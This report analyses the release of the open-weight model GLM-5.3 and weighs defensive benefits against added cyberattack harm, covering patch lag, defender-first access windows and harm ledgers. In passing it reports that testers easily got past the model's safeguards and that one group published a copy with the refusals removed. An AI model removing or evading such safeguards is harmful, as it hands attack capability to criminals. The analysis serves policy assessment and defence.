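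Among the AI users in that survey, 21% were still running pilots and 33% had deployed AI without making it essential. The remaining 45%, about 35% of all respondents, described their deployment as mature, mission-critical or almost fully autonomous. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports similar figures for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Of these centres, 79% use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. An assessor who needs one number for regular use should start from about a third, rather than the four-fifths that use AI at all.

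In Bromiley's survey, 53% of respondents used Microsoft's Copilot and 32% used open-source AI tools. The open-source category can include much besides open-weight language models, so even a third is too high an estimate of the share using a particular open-weight model. More encouragingly, the share using AI in application security, which includes testing a company's own software for flaws, rose from 37% the year before to two-thirds.

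Large organisations are somewhat ahead. In ISC2's survey, 37% of those with more than 10,000 employees were already using AI tools. It is harder to estimate when hospitals and utilities will have protection. More than half of Bromiley's respondents worked in technology, cybersecurity, finance or government, so the overall result is weak evidence about a rural hospital. Some infrastructure operators also have custom-built industrial systems that they cannot patch and must protect in some other way, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

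Volunteer maintainers can approve a new tool in an afternoon, but they have nobody free to check its output. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of curl's reporting programme and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty to backlogs. An assessor therefore needs to estimate a separate delay for each group of defenders. A large company may lose most of its time to approval and integration, a volunteer project to checking and repair, and a utility to installation.

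### Whether defenders will adopt faster than attackers

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that AI could favour defenders if they adopt it quickly. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. They also control the software and networks under attack, and can use AI to check them before release. In Saxe's view, defenders also have more reason to use AI, because they are already losing. A skilled and well-funded team can break into any organisation with traditional methods, so AI has less to offer it. As evidence, Saxe notes that AI tools for deceiving people have been widely available for a few years without completely changing how attackers work.

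Having many defenders helps most when they share software. One volunteer's fix to the zip program can protect every user, but a million users still have to install it. The processors help a small hospital less, because most belong to technology companies.

Qualys's records suggest that lack of motivation is not what holds defenders back. In 2025, organisations closed more instances of known-exploited flaws than in any previous year. But the total number of instances had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and the number still open after 28 days had risen from 31 million to 184 million. Saxe's point about motive also applies mainly to skilled attackers, because a beginner who could not break into anything before has as much reason to adopt AI as any defender.

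The International AI Safety Report raises the more serious difficulty that critical sectors need quality assurance before they can rely on an AI tool, but attackers can skip it. For example, a hospital has to make sure a new tool won't shut down equipment its patients depend on, while a criminal can use the tool on a victim without testing it first.

Bromiley's survey shows why defenders can't safely skip these checks either. Sixty-three percent of practitioners reported significant shortcomings in how AI detected or responded to threats. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year.

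Saxe's argument is therefore most convincing for large software companies, which have the processors and staff and can repair their own code. For hospitals and utilities, an assessor should assume that attackers will start using a new model first unless evidence shows otherwise.

But some of the work Saxe recommends avoids much of the delay. Saxe wants defenders to use AI to find administration pages exposed to the internet, accounts without a second login check, and old software with known flaws. An organisation can often fix these problems itself without waiting for a maintainer to write a patch. The chain of 1,000 flaw reports doesn't include this benefit, so an assessor should estimate it separately, and credit the release only with what hosted models or GLM-5.2 could not have done.

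### What shortens the lag

Releasing software more often is the simplest way to shorten the patch gap. Firefox now gets a new version about once a week. If developers finish fixes on random days, the average wait for the next release is three or four days with weekly releases and two weeks with four-weekly ones. Automatic updates can then install the fix without the user doing anything. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox showed that these measures don't close the gap completely.

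Organisations can also decide more carefully what to patch first. In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to set patching deadlines by risk, partly because AI may leave less time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes. Agencies have three days to patch the most dangerous flaws and can put off low-risk ones, sometimes until a system's next major upgrade, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. ExecutiveGov reports that they have 180 days, until about 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines, so it is too early to look for results.

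The average installation time may therefore become less informative for an assessor. Agencies should install fixes for dangerous flaws sooner and fixes for minor ones later, and most of the flaws that AI tools have recently reported to curl were minor.

The US government has also tried to speed up the steps between a vulnerability report and an installed fix. In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for these reports that is supposed to reduce duplicate scanning and tell defenders what to fix first. The Treasury leads it, and CISA helps run it. Reports go to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of flaws.

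Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse could provide real value by checking reports before they reach maintainers, removing duplicates and sending fixes to everyone affected. But she also said that CERT/CC lacks the funding for enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive warns that reports could wait there for weeks or months. A central store of unpatched flaws would also attract hackers.

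Gold Eagle's reach is also limited because participation is voluntary, and most people who find a flaw will probably still tell the software's maker first. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points to signs of an early emphasis on financial institutions, which may leave hospitals and utilities waiting. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and the software security firm Chainguard have started their own coordination projects, and nobody has yet explained how these will fit with the government's.

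The experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed were most hopeful about Gold Eagle's ability to publicise patches and advise infrastructure operators on them. In the chain of 1,000 reports, this would raise the share of fixes that users install in time. If that share rose from 50% to 60%, the number of protected flaws would rise from 60 to 72. The clearinghouse would also speed up repairs unrelated to the released model, so an assessor has to include it in the comparison case too.

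There is little public evidence of Gold Eagle's results. The White House statement says that the clearinghouse has begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, but it does not say how many patches have resulted. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive still found its value unclear. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline immediately so that people could later tell whether the programme had helped. A useful baseline would be the median times from report to fix and from fix to installation for similar software before July. Without such a comparison, an assessor has no good reason to assume that Gold Eagle shortens the lag.

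### Signs that an adoption assumption is wrong

Downloads are easy to count but don't reliably show defensive use, because one company may download GLM-5.3's files repeatedly and attackers download them too. A better measure would be the number of released fixes whose developers credit the model.

Survey results can also mix use with intentions. Tarre (2026), in *AI adoption rises as cybersecurity staff feel squeezed*, reports that 83% of organisations are using AI for cybersecurity or planning to adopt it, so the figure includes organisations that don't yet have a working system. Bromiley's 78% similarly includes pilots, so citing it as a deployment rate overstates deployment. It is also weak evidence about GLM-5.3, because most of the people it counts use something else.

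Hours saved can be misleading even where a team has deployed a tool, because the team could report a large saving while the tool was missing attacks. In Bromiley's survey, 45% of respondents tracked savings in time and cost, but only 25% tracked the share of real threats that the AI caught.

An assessor should also be suspicious of a forecast that has repairs rising in proportion to reports, or a volunteer project repairing flaws as quickly as Mozilla does. The best check is to attach a date to the forecast. Suppose an assessor expects maintainers to fix 240 of the 600 valid flaws by the end of February. If they have fixed only 60 by then, the share fixed is 10% instead of 40%, and the credit falls from 60 protected flaws to 15.

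## Testing the alternative of giving defenders the model first

A developer can let chosen security teams use a model without publishing its weights, either permanently or for a fixed period before publishing them. The fixed period is called a defender-first window.

The comparison case should include whatever the developer would do instead of publishing the model. In the zip-archive example, the release adds 20 break-ins a year and prevents 25. Suppose the maintainers could have used the same model through a restricted programme that attackers could not enter, and that their repairs would have prevented 15 of the 25. Only the other ten then count as benefits of the release. Publishing the model leads to five fewer break-ins a year than keeping it from everybody, but ten more than the restricted programme.

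This test can remove most of the credit a release gets for its defensive uses, so giving defenders the model first has to be a realistic alternative. It was for GLM-5.3, because Z.ai gave selected partners early access and could have continued that arrangement.

### Who got early access

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in early April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. They included launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. All of them had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. About a week later, according to the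 South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), the company opened Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards.

OpenAI introduced its Daybreak programme in May (The Hacker News, 2026). *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two levels of access that the company added in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer blocks on security work, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI accepts individuals as well as organisations, but it verifies their identity, monitors what they do and requires legal attestations.

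The difference between the access levels is large. OpenAI tested how often its models complete advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% of them with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a Blue member can do everything that unrestricted weights would allow. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a select group of Red customers, with other Red customers to follow.

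Z.ai's delay lasted only two weeks. Z.ai said selected security partners would first evaluate the model in controlled settings, according to a statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Axios reported that the company wanted the time to test and strengthen its own safety controls, which is a different aim from repairing other people's software before attackers get the weights. Still, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which co-wrote Z.ai's risk framework, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

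The partners were also not the only ones with access to the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights came out, lists the hosted model as available through Z.ai's paid interface and through subscriptions starting at $18 a month. Z.ai reserved sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, but Fasano and colleagues found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to get past in their tests. If the hosted model's safeguards were equally weak, a criminal with a subscription could have started misusing it on the first day.

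### The chance of finishing in time

Early access gives defenders a head start only if they have protection in place before attackers get an equivalent model. Commey gives the chance of this for one selected defender as

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Selected defenders finish putting protection in place at a yearly rate μ (mu), so they take 1/μ years on average. As before, attackers would obtain an adequate substitute by themselves at a yearly rate λ. The window lasts τ (tau) years, after which the developer publishes the weights.

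The fraction μ ÷ (μ + λ) is the chance that the defender would finish before the attackers if the window never closed. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Commey's baseline has μ = 2.5, an average of 146 days, and λ = 0.95, so the fraction is 2.5 ÷ 3.45, or about 0.72. For a two-week window, τ is 2/52 and the part in brackets is about 0.12. Multiplying the fraction by the part in brackets gives a chance of 9%. The table compares this with a case in which defenders take two years on average and attackers three months.

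| Length of window | μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 | μ = 0.5, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| Six months | 60% | 10% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 11% |

In the last column, a longer window barely helps, because attackers usually get a substitute long before defenders are ready. All these rates are illustrative.

The 9% figure for a two-week head start is probably too high, because Commey again assumes that defenders become protected at a steady rate, even in the first week. Protection takes several steps, and repair and installation alone took 73 days in the earlier invented timetable for a software maker. If every selected defender needed exactly 146 days, none would finish within two weeks. With a six-month head start, 68% would finish before the attackers had a substitute.

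Anthropic did not publish Mythos Preview's weights, so Glasswing's window in effect ended the day GLM-5.3's weights appeared. At the baseline rates, the April partners, who had a little under five months, had a roughly 54% chance of finishing in time. The June group had a little under three months and a roughly 41% chance. The chances would be higher against opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get a substitute.

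Commey's formula leaves out leaks. A member might misuse its access or have its password stolen. Either would give attackers another route to the model, which raises λ. If each of 200 members leaks access at a rate of 1/400 a year, the programme leaks at a rate of 0.5 a year. That would lower the six-month chance from 60% to 55%. Admitting more defenders therefore widens the protection but also makes it more likely that a leak ends the head start early.

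### Defenders outside the selection

The most common objection to these programmes is that they leave out small organisations and volunteers. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, but not the open-source projects they depend on, which lack such budgets. Z.ai made a similar argument when it announced GLM-5.3, saying that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and smaller security teams (Baptista and Chen). Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, which supports the objection. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 or so members are about one in a thousand of those who need the tools.

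Giving the model to a few vendors first can still protect many users, because each vendor's fixes reach everyone who runs its software. Anthropic chose Glasswing's members partly on this basis, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A clinic that has never heard of Glasswing still gets the repaired browser and operating system through automatic updates. The share of break-ins that go through software maintained by members would therefore be a better measure of coverage than the number of members.

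This reply is convincing for browsers and operating systems, but less so for the open-source components inside them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* cites an estimate that open source underpins 70% to 90% of modern software, so a large vendor may fix its own code and still ship a faulty library maintained by a volunteer.

A restricted programme can help those volunteers without asking them to run the model. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offers projects free scans by the company's strongest models, like the scan that curl asked for. OpenAI works with the security firm Trail of Bits on Patch the Planet, which sends maintainers tested patches. It has produced 1,885 findings in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. The accepted patches equal about 24% of the findings, whereas maintainers had patched 12% of Anthropic's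 reports by November. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, and OpenAI's covers only 65 projects, but overworked volunteers may well prefer a finished patch to another report.

OpenAI has also promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. That could answer much of the objection, but an assessor should count only the defenders who use the credits, since small organisations may have nobody to do the work.

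Even generous access would leave some defenders' needs unmet. A vendor's patch doesn't help a clinic that has to analyse confidential logs on its own machines. Hosted access can also stop without warning. Anthropic reported that the US government had issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such an order would not stop a model that a hospital was already running locally.

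Suppose better repairs could prevent 100 break-ins a year, of which 70 go through products made by members of a restricted programme, 20 through volunteer projects, and ten through abandoned software. The members have the model whether or not the weights are published, so the release gets no credit for the 70. If free scans and donated patches would prevent half of the 20 break-ins through volunteer projects, at most ten remain for the release to prevent. Abandoned software gets no repairs under either policy. An assessor who ignored the restricted alternative might have credited the release with preventing up to 90 break-ins.

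The result would be quite different if the programme covered little of the software that attackers use. Commey accounts for this with a number for defensive reach, which reflects both how many defenders there are and the variety of code and settings they cover. In the illustrative baseline, reach is 1.00 for open release, 0.48 for the selected defenders in a window, and 0.18 for controlled access without later publication. An assessor can make a rough estimate of protection by multiplying the chance of finishing in time by the reach. By this estimate, a six-month window provides about 29% of the protection that would exist if all defenders were ready in time, and a two-week window provides about 4%.

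Commey also compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing immediately with safeguards gave the best result in 43.6% of them, a window followed by publication in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend strongly on the ranges that Commey chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right. But they give good reason not to assume that either a window or immediate release is always better than the other.

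### Evidence that a window worked

Fasano and colleagues describe Glasswing as a head start for defenders and cite the number of vulnerabilities that its members found. A developer can easily report that number, or how many members a programme has, but neither measures whether users were protected in time. Better evidence would be the share of those vulnerabilities that users had patched by 28 August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3.

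To calculate that share, members would have to record when they found each serious flaw, when they released the fix and how quickly users installed it. They could publish the totals without revealing unpatched flaws. Z.ai's partners would probably have few installed fixes to report from their two weeks. In May, Anthropic reported that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a flaw reported by a partner on the day of Z.ai's announcement would have been patched at about the time the weights came out, and users would still have had to install the patch.

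An assessor also needs to know what would have happened without early access, because large vendors repair flaws anyway. Glasswing's April and June groups allow a rough comparison. Researchers could run GLM-5.3 on both groups' software as it stood at the start of April and again as it stood on 28 August, and count the serious flaws in each version. If early access helped, the number should have fallen further in the April group. One weakness of this comparison is that the April group includes some of the world's richest software companies, which can repair code faster.

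Records of later attacks would help show whether the programme selected the right members. If attackers with open models mostly used flaws that members had not yet repaired in their products, the early-access window was too short. If they mostly used flaws in software from outside the programme, a longer window with the same members would not have helped much.

An absence of attacks is weaker evidence. Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Defenders may have been well prepared, but attackers may have been slow to adopt the model, or investigators may have been unable to tell which model an attacker used. Without evidence of what Z.ai's partners repaired before 28 August, an assessor has no reason to credit the two-week delay with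 preventing attacks.

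## Combining the estimates in a worked assessment

An assessor who has estimated the defensive credit and the added harm can set one against the other in a ledger. The ledger below is for a model like GLM-5.3 and covers only the harm from cyberattacks in the first year after release. All its inputs are illustrative, so the totals do not show whether Z.ai should have published the weights.

The assessor first sets baseline harm at 100. This stands for all the harm that cyberattacks would cause in the year if the developer did not publish the model. If that harm came to $10 billion, each point would be worth $100 million. The two sides are then:

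defensive credit = 100 × share of harm falling on defenders who adopt the model × fraction of it they prevent × share who had no substitute

added harm = 100 × growth in harm that attackers' use would cause × share of that growth due to the release

| Illustrative input | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm falling on adopting defenders | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Fraction they prevent with the model | 0.20 | 0.25 |
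| Share who had no substitute | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Defensive credit | 3 | 12 |
| Growth in harm from attackers' use | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Share of that growth due to the release | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Added harm | 9 | 3 |
| Net result | 6 worse | 9 better |

Attackers' use of the model would raise harm by 15% in both cases. In case one, 40% of that increase would have happened anyway, because some attackers would have found a substitute. In case two, 80% would have happened anyway, because attackers would have used other routes, such as stolen accounts for closed models, while most defenders had nothing comparable.

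Case one would break even only if the defenders who adopt the tool bore 90% of all harm instead of 30%, since 100 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 is 9. Almost no tool could reach that share in its first year.

The adoption figure has to count defenders only for the part of the year they are protected. If defenders who bear half of all harm are protected for only the last 216 days, or 59% of the year, they add about 0.30 to the figure. A clinic that has never used the model still counts if its software vendor used it and the clinic has installed the resulting fixes. The assessor should also weight the share of defenders without a substitute by harm, because a thousand small firms may suffer less damage than one large bank.

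The 0.60 for attackers is an average over very different groups. Sophisticated attackers might account for five points of the growth, with 30% of that due to the release. Opportunistic attackers might account for the other ten, with 75% due to the release. Together these add 1.5 + 7.5 = 9 points. If every sophisticated attacker already had a substitute, their 1.5 points would disappear. Commey analyses this situation for a state agency and concludes that withholding the model would then disadvantage defenders without weakening the agency, so only the other harm it prevents could justify it. In case one, that other harm is large, because the opportunists' 7.5 points are still more than twice the credit.

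### Which inputs change the sign

The next table gives the value at which each input would bring the net result to zero if the others stayed the same.

| Input | Case one | Break-even | Case two | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm falling on adopting defenders | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Fraction prevented | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Defenders without a substitute | 0.50 | None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
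| Growth from attackers' use | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Growth due to the release | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Case one has no break-even value for substitutes, because the credit would be only 6 even if no defender had a substitute. No single input in the table would reverse case one unless it changed by a factor of three or more, and case two is about equally stable. Both results are less stable than this suggests, because several inputs can be wrong at once.

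Some of the inputs also change together. Suppose a rival company publishes an equally good model a month later. The share of attackers' growth due to the first release might fall from 0.60 to 0.20, which by itself would bring the net result in case one to zero. But defenders can download the rival model too, so an assessor who adjusts only one side will get the wrong answer. If the share of defenders without a substitute falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the credit drops to 1.2 while the added harm drops to 3, and the release still makes things 1.8 points worse.

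### Reporting ranges and gross figures

Since nobody has measured these inputs well, the assessor should give each one a low and a high value. For case one, these values might be 0.20 and 0.40 for adoption, 0.10 and 0.30 for the fraction prevented, 0.30 and 0.70 for defenders without a substitute, 0.05 and 0.30 for the growth from attackers' use, and 0.40 and 0.80 for the share of that growth due to the release.

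The credit then runs from 0.6 to 8.4 and the added harm from 2 to 24. At the extremes, the release reduces harm by 6.4 points or increases it by 23.4. Five inputs with two values each can be combined in 32 ways, and the release reduces harm in six of them. All six use the low value for the growth from attackers' use, so that input is the most worth measuring.

The release reduces harm in six of the 32 combinations, but this fraction is not a probability, because it depends on the values the assessor chose. If the assessor lowers the high value for growth from 0.30 to 0.10, the count rises to nine, although the model hasn't changed.

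The result in case two can also reverse. If attackers' use would raise harm by 30% and the release accounts for 0.30 of that, the added harm is 9 points. If defenders also prevent only 0.15 of the harm they face, the credit falls to 7.2 points, and a release that looked clearly good is 1.8 points worse than withholding. An assessor who required a good result with every input at its worst would reject almost any release. It is more useful to report the central result and the smallest number of plausible errors that would reverse it, which is three here.

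An assessment should report the gross figures beside the net, because two releases with the same net result can differ greatly in how uncertain that result is. A release with a credit of 3 and added harm of 9 has a net harm of 6 points, and so does one with a credit of 40 and added harm of 46. If each gross figure could be 20% too high or too low, the first release would have a net harm of between 3.6 and 8.4 points, while the second could have anything from a net benefit of 11.2 points to a net harm of 23.2.

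### Commey's simulation of four policies

The ledger compares publishing a model with one alternative, while Commey compares the four policies described earlier, which range from controlled access to immediate publication with minimal restrictions. The score for each policy is its benefits minus its harms over time, less a one-time loss because nobody can recall published weights. Harm a year from now counts about 70% as much as harm today.

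Commey's benefits are much broader than the ledger's and include privacy, competition and local control of the technology. Commey's measure of harm also grows faster than attackers' lead over defenders. Widening that lead from zero to one adds 0.68 units of harm, and widening it from one to two adds 0.91. The ledger counts every point of harm equally, which may understate the damage when attackers get far ahead.

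With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores −1.067, immediate publication with safeguards −1.112, controlled access −1.459, and publication with minimal restrictions −1.955. The first two scores differ by only 0.045. The best window is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so its length is not a recommendation.

Varying thirteen inputs produced 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was the best option in some of them. The next table compares the lowest and highest quarters of the range for four of the inputs.

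| Input | Policy | Wins in lowest quarter | Wins in highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes | Controlled access | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Misuse by opportunistic attackers | Controlled access | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Gain from having many independent defenders | Publication with safeguards | 26.8% | 60.4% |
| Size of the broader benefits of release | Controlled access | 31.5% | 6.5% |

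The first row represents the argument that withholding a model mainly delays defenders, and it matters less than misuse by opportunists. The last row matters to anyone comparing these results with the ledger. Two people could agree on every figure for cyber harm and still prefer different policies because they value privacy or competition differently.

The bounds matter as much as the inputs. When Commey narrowed all the ranges, controlled access came first in 7.7% of settings instead of 18.3%. When Commey widened them, it came first in 32.3%, almost as often as publication with safeguards (33.4%). The 32 combinations have the same problem on a smaller scale. The window came first in 642 settings, but its lead was less than 0.01 in 118 of them.

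Commey modelled delays of up to nine months before each side could use the published weights, keeping the other inputs at their baseline values. With these adoption lags, immediate publication with safeguards beat the window only when defenders started using the model before sophisticated attackers did. An assessor who expects attackers to start first, as the earlier timetable of 149 days against 18 assumed, would therefore find that Commey's model favours a window.

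### Common errors

Four mistakes are easy to make in this kind of ledger, and each example below makes case one look better than it is.

| Error | Effect on case one | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a repair twice | The credit rises from 3 to 6 | Two entries cover the same flaws |
| Crediting a benefit from another field | Five points for earlier outbreak warnings raise the credit to 8 | The benefit does not reduce any of the 100 points of cyber harm |
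| Counting access as protection | An adoption figure of 0.80 raises the credit to 8 | The figure comes from downloads, accounts or a survey, with no installed fixes to support it |
| Using different comparison cases | Treating defenders as if none had a substitute raises the credit to 6 | The two sides assume different tools or dates |

None of these errors alone reverses the result. But an assessor who made both of the last two would calculate a credit of 16 and conclude that the release made things 7 points better instead of 6 points worse.

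Double counting is especially easy with software flaws. Pesoli and colleagues note that a suspected flaw, a confirmed flaw and a proof that the flaw is dangerous may all concern the same defect, so adding the three totals counts it three times. Several finders can also report the same flaw. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), OpenAI and the security firm Calif independently reported the same underlying problem in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, on 11 August 2026, and the cloud security company Wiz followed with another way to attack it. Users got one set of repairs, although each of the three could fairly announce a discovery.

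Counting reports can overstate the protection they provide. In the same account, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and mid-October, and also worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce.

Mismatched comparison cases are harder to spot when the assessor doesn't write down the assumptions. Zhang proposes describing each attacker before testing begins by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register their analysis plans before they see a trial's data. Describing defenders the same way would also help. If the assessor assumes a criminal with $5,000 and three months, the ledger should also include what a volunteer project could do with its own money and time.

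### Lambert's prediction and October 2026

In April 2026, many people expected serious trouble if a model like Claude Mythos Preview became freely available. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thought such a model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and Anthropic warned that the consequences could be severe. Nathan Lambert was sceptical of these warnings, but his Interconnects article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* accepted that the danger to software was far more tangible than the dangers people had attributed to GPT-4.

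By 6 October, GLM-5.3 was at that level of capability and no serious attack had been publicly attributed to it. Lambert was now more confident, and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become open-weight in April. Lambert thought there would have been more incidents as existing trouble accelerated, but no sudden jump in risk.

A series of serious disclosures, which some people called Black October, followed two weeks later. On 21 October PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) cites an estimate that they affected more than 70% of the internet. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. GitLab,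 which many companies use to store and manage their code, fixed a flaw that had the maximum severity score of 10.0 and affected 12 years of releases, according to *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (The Hacker News, 2026).

Some of the harm was real. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported that a suspected China-linked group had used AI to help exploit the flaws and take full control of 25 servers.

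On 25 October, in a podcast with Florian Brand, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) asked whether the two of them had been wrong and what would change their minds. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the October claim but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies handle software. Lambert also admitted that the original post should have defined the word.

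That admission matters because a vague prediction is compatible with almost any balance of harm caused and harm prevented. In case one, attackers' use of the released model adds 9% to cyber harm. Most people would call that an acceleration, so Lambert could be right that there was no sudden jump even if the release did three times as much harm as it prevented. Six weeks without a famous attack would not have revealed the net increase of 6% either, since cyber harm can easily vary by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

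The October disclosures are no better as a test of the GLM-5.3 release, because Calif began its audit of PHP on 30 July and reported the first flaw on 11 August, 17 days before Z.ai published the weights. The defenders who found the PHP flaws used closed models, which Silcock identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. That first flaw was also older than any of these models. A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of it in 2024, but nobody could show how to exploit it, and the security team could not agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure and blames the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

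In August, Calif had a working attack, and the repair became the PHP Foundation's top security priority. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders use exploits mainly to prove that a bug matters. The PHP case is a good example, and it complicates the assessment a little, because skill at building exploits can also raise the fraction of harm that defenders prevent. Even then, PHP's users waited 71 days from Calif's report to the fix.

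The attacks are hard to attribute too. Whoever tried to exploit PHP before the fixes came out may have found the flaws independently or learned of them from someone involved in the repair. AI help in the later attack could have come from GLM-5.3, another open model or a closed one. A rise in disclosures is ambiguous by itself, since successful defenders would also produce one. Reports of overworked incident responders could mean that the system was working, as Lambert thought, or that attackers were winning.

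To isolate the effect of one release, researchers would need to compare attacks on two groups of known flaws before and after 28 August. The first group would contain flaws that GLM-5.3 can exploit but earlier open models cannot, and the second would contain flaws that both can exploit. If attacks on the first group rose from 10 a month to 30 while attacks on the second rose from 10 to 15, the release would be a plausible cause of the difference. Within a few months, the effects of newer models would be hard to separate from those of GLM-5.3, so researchers would have to collect the data soon.

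### When to reopen an assessment

A ledger made before the release is a forecast, and some events should make the assessor redo it before the next generation of models arrives. Commey lists four: another country's developer publishes new weights, the cost of running models falls sharply, people are seen removing a model's safeguards, or defenders fail to put promised protections in place.

For GLM-5.3, two of these happened almost at once. Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, in late August. According to *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (jyn, 2026), it runs on hardware that costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000, and by 4 September another group had published a copy with the refusals removed. The price matters more, because it puts a model within reach of both small companies and small-time criminals. An assessor would have to measure how much of the larger model's skill the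 smaller one keeps, then revise both the adoption figure and the growth from attackers' use. Removing the refusals matters less, because the larger model's safeguards already failed between 64% and 100% of the time in tests by Fasano and colleagues.

Lawfare, which covers law and national security, suggests that governments track how many unknown flaws each new model finds, how severe they are, whether the number is rising, whether vendors are fixing them, and what older and open models can find. Severity and repair deserve the most attention, because the number of flaws alone is a poor measure of harm.

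The assessor can use the break-even values as more exact triggers for reopening the assessment. Someone who approved a release on the figures in case two should reopen it if adopting defenders turn out to bear close to 15% of harm instead of 60%, or if most attackers turn out to have had no substitute. It would be sensible to do so well before either limit, say when adoption falls below 30%, because other inputs may have worsened at the same time.

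By then the developer can no longer withdraw the weights, but it can still decide whether to publish the next model, and a government can fund repairs to the software that attackers are targeting with the current one. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in about two months, so a review that waits for a full year of data could easily come after the next release.
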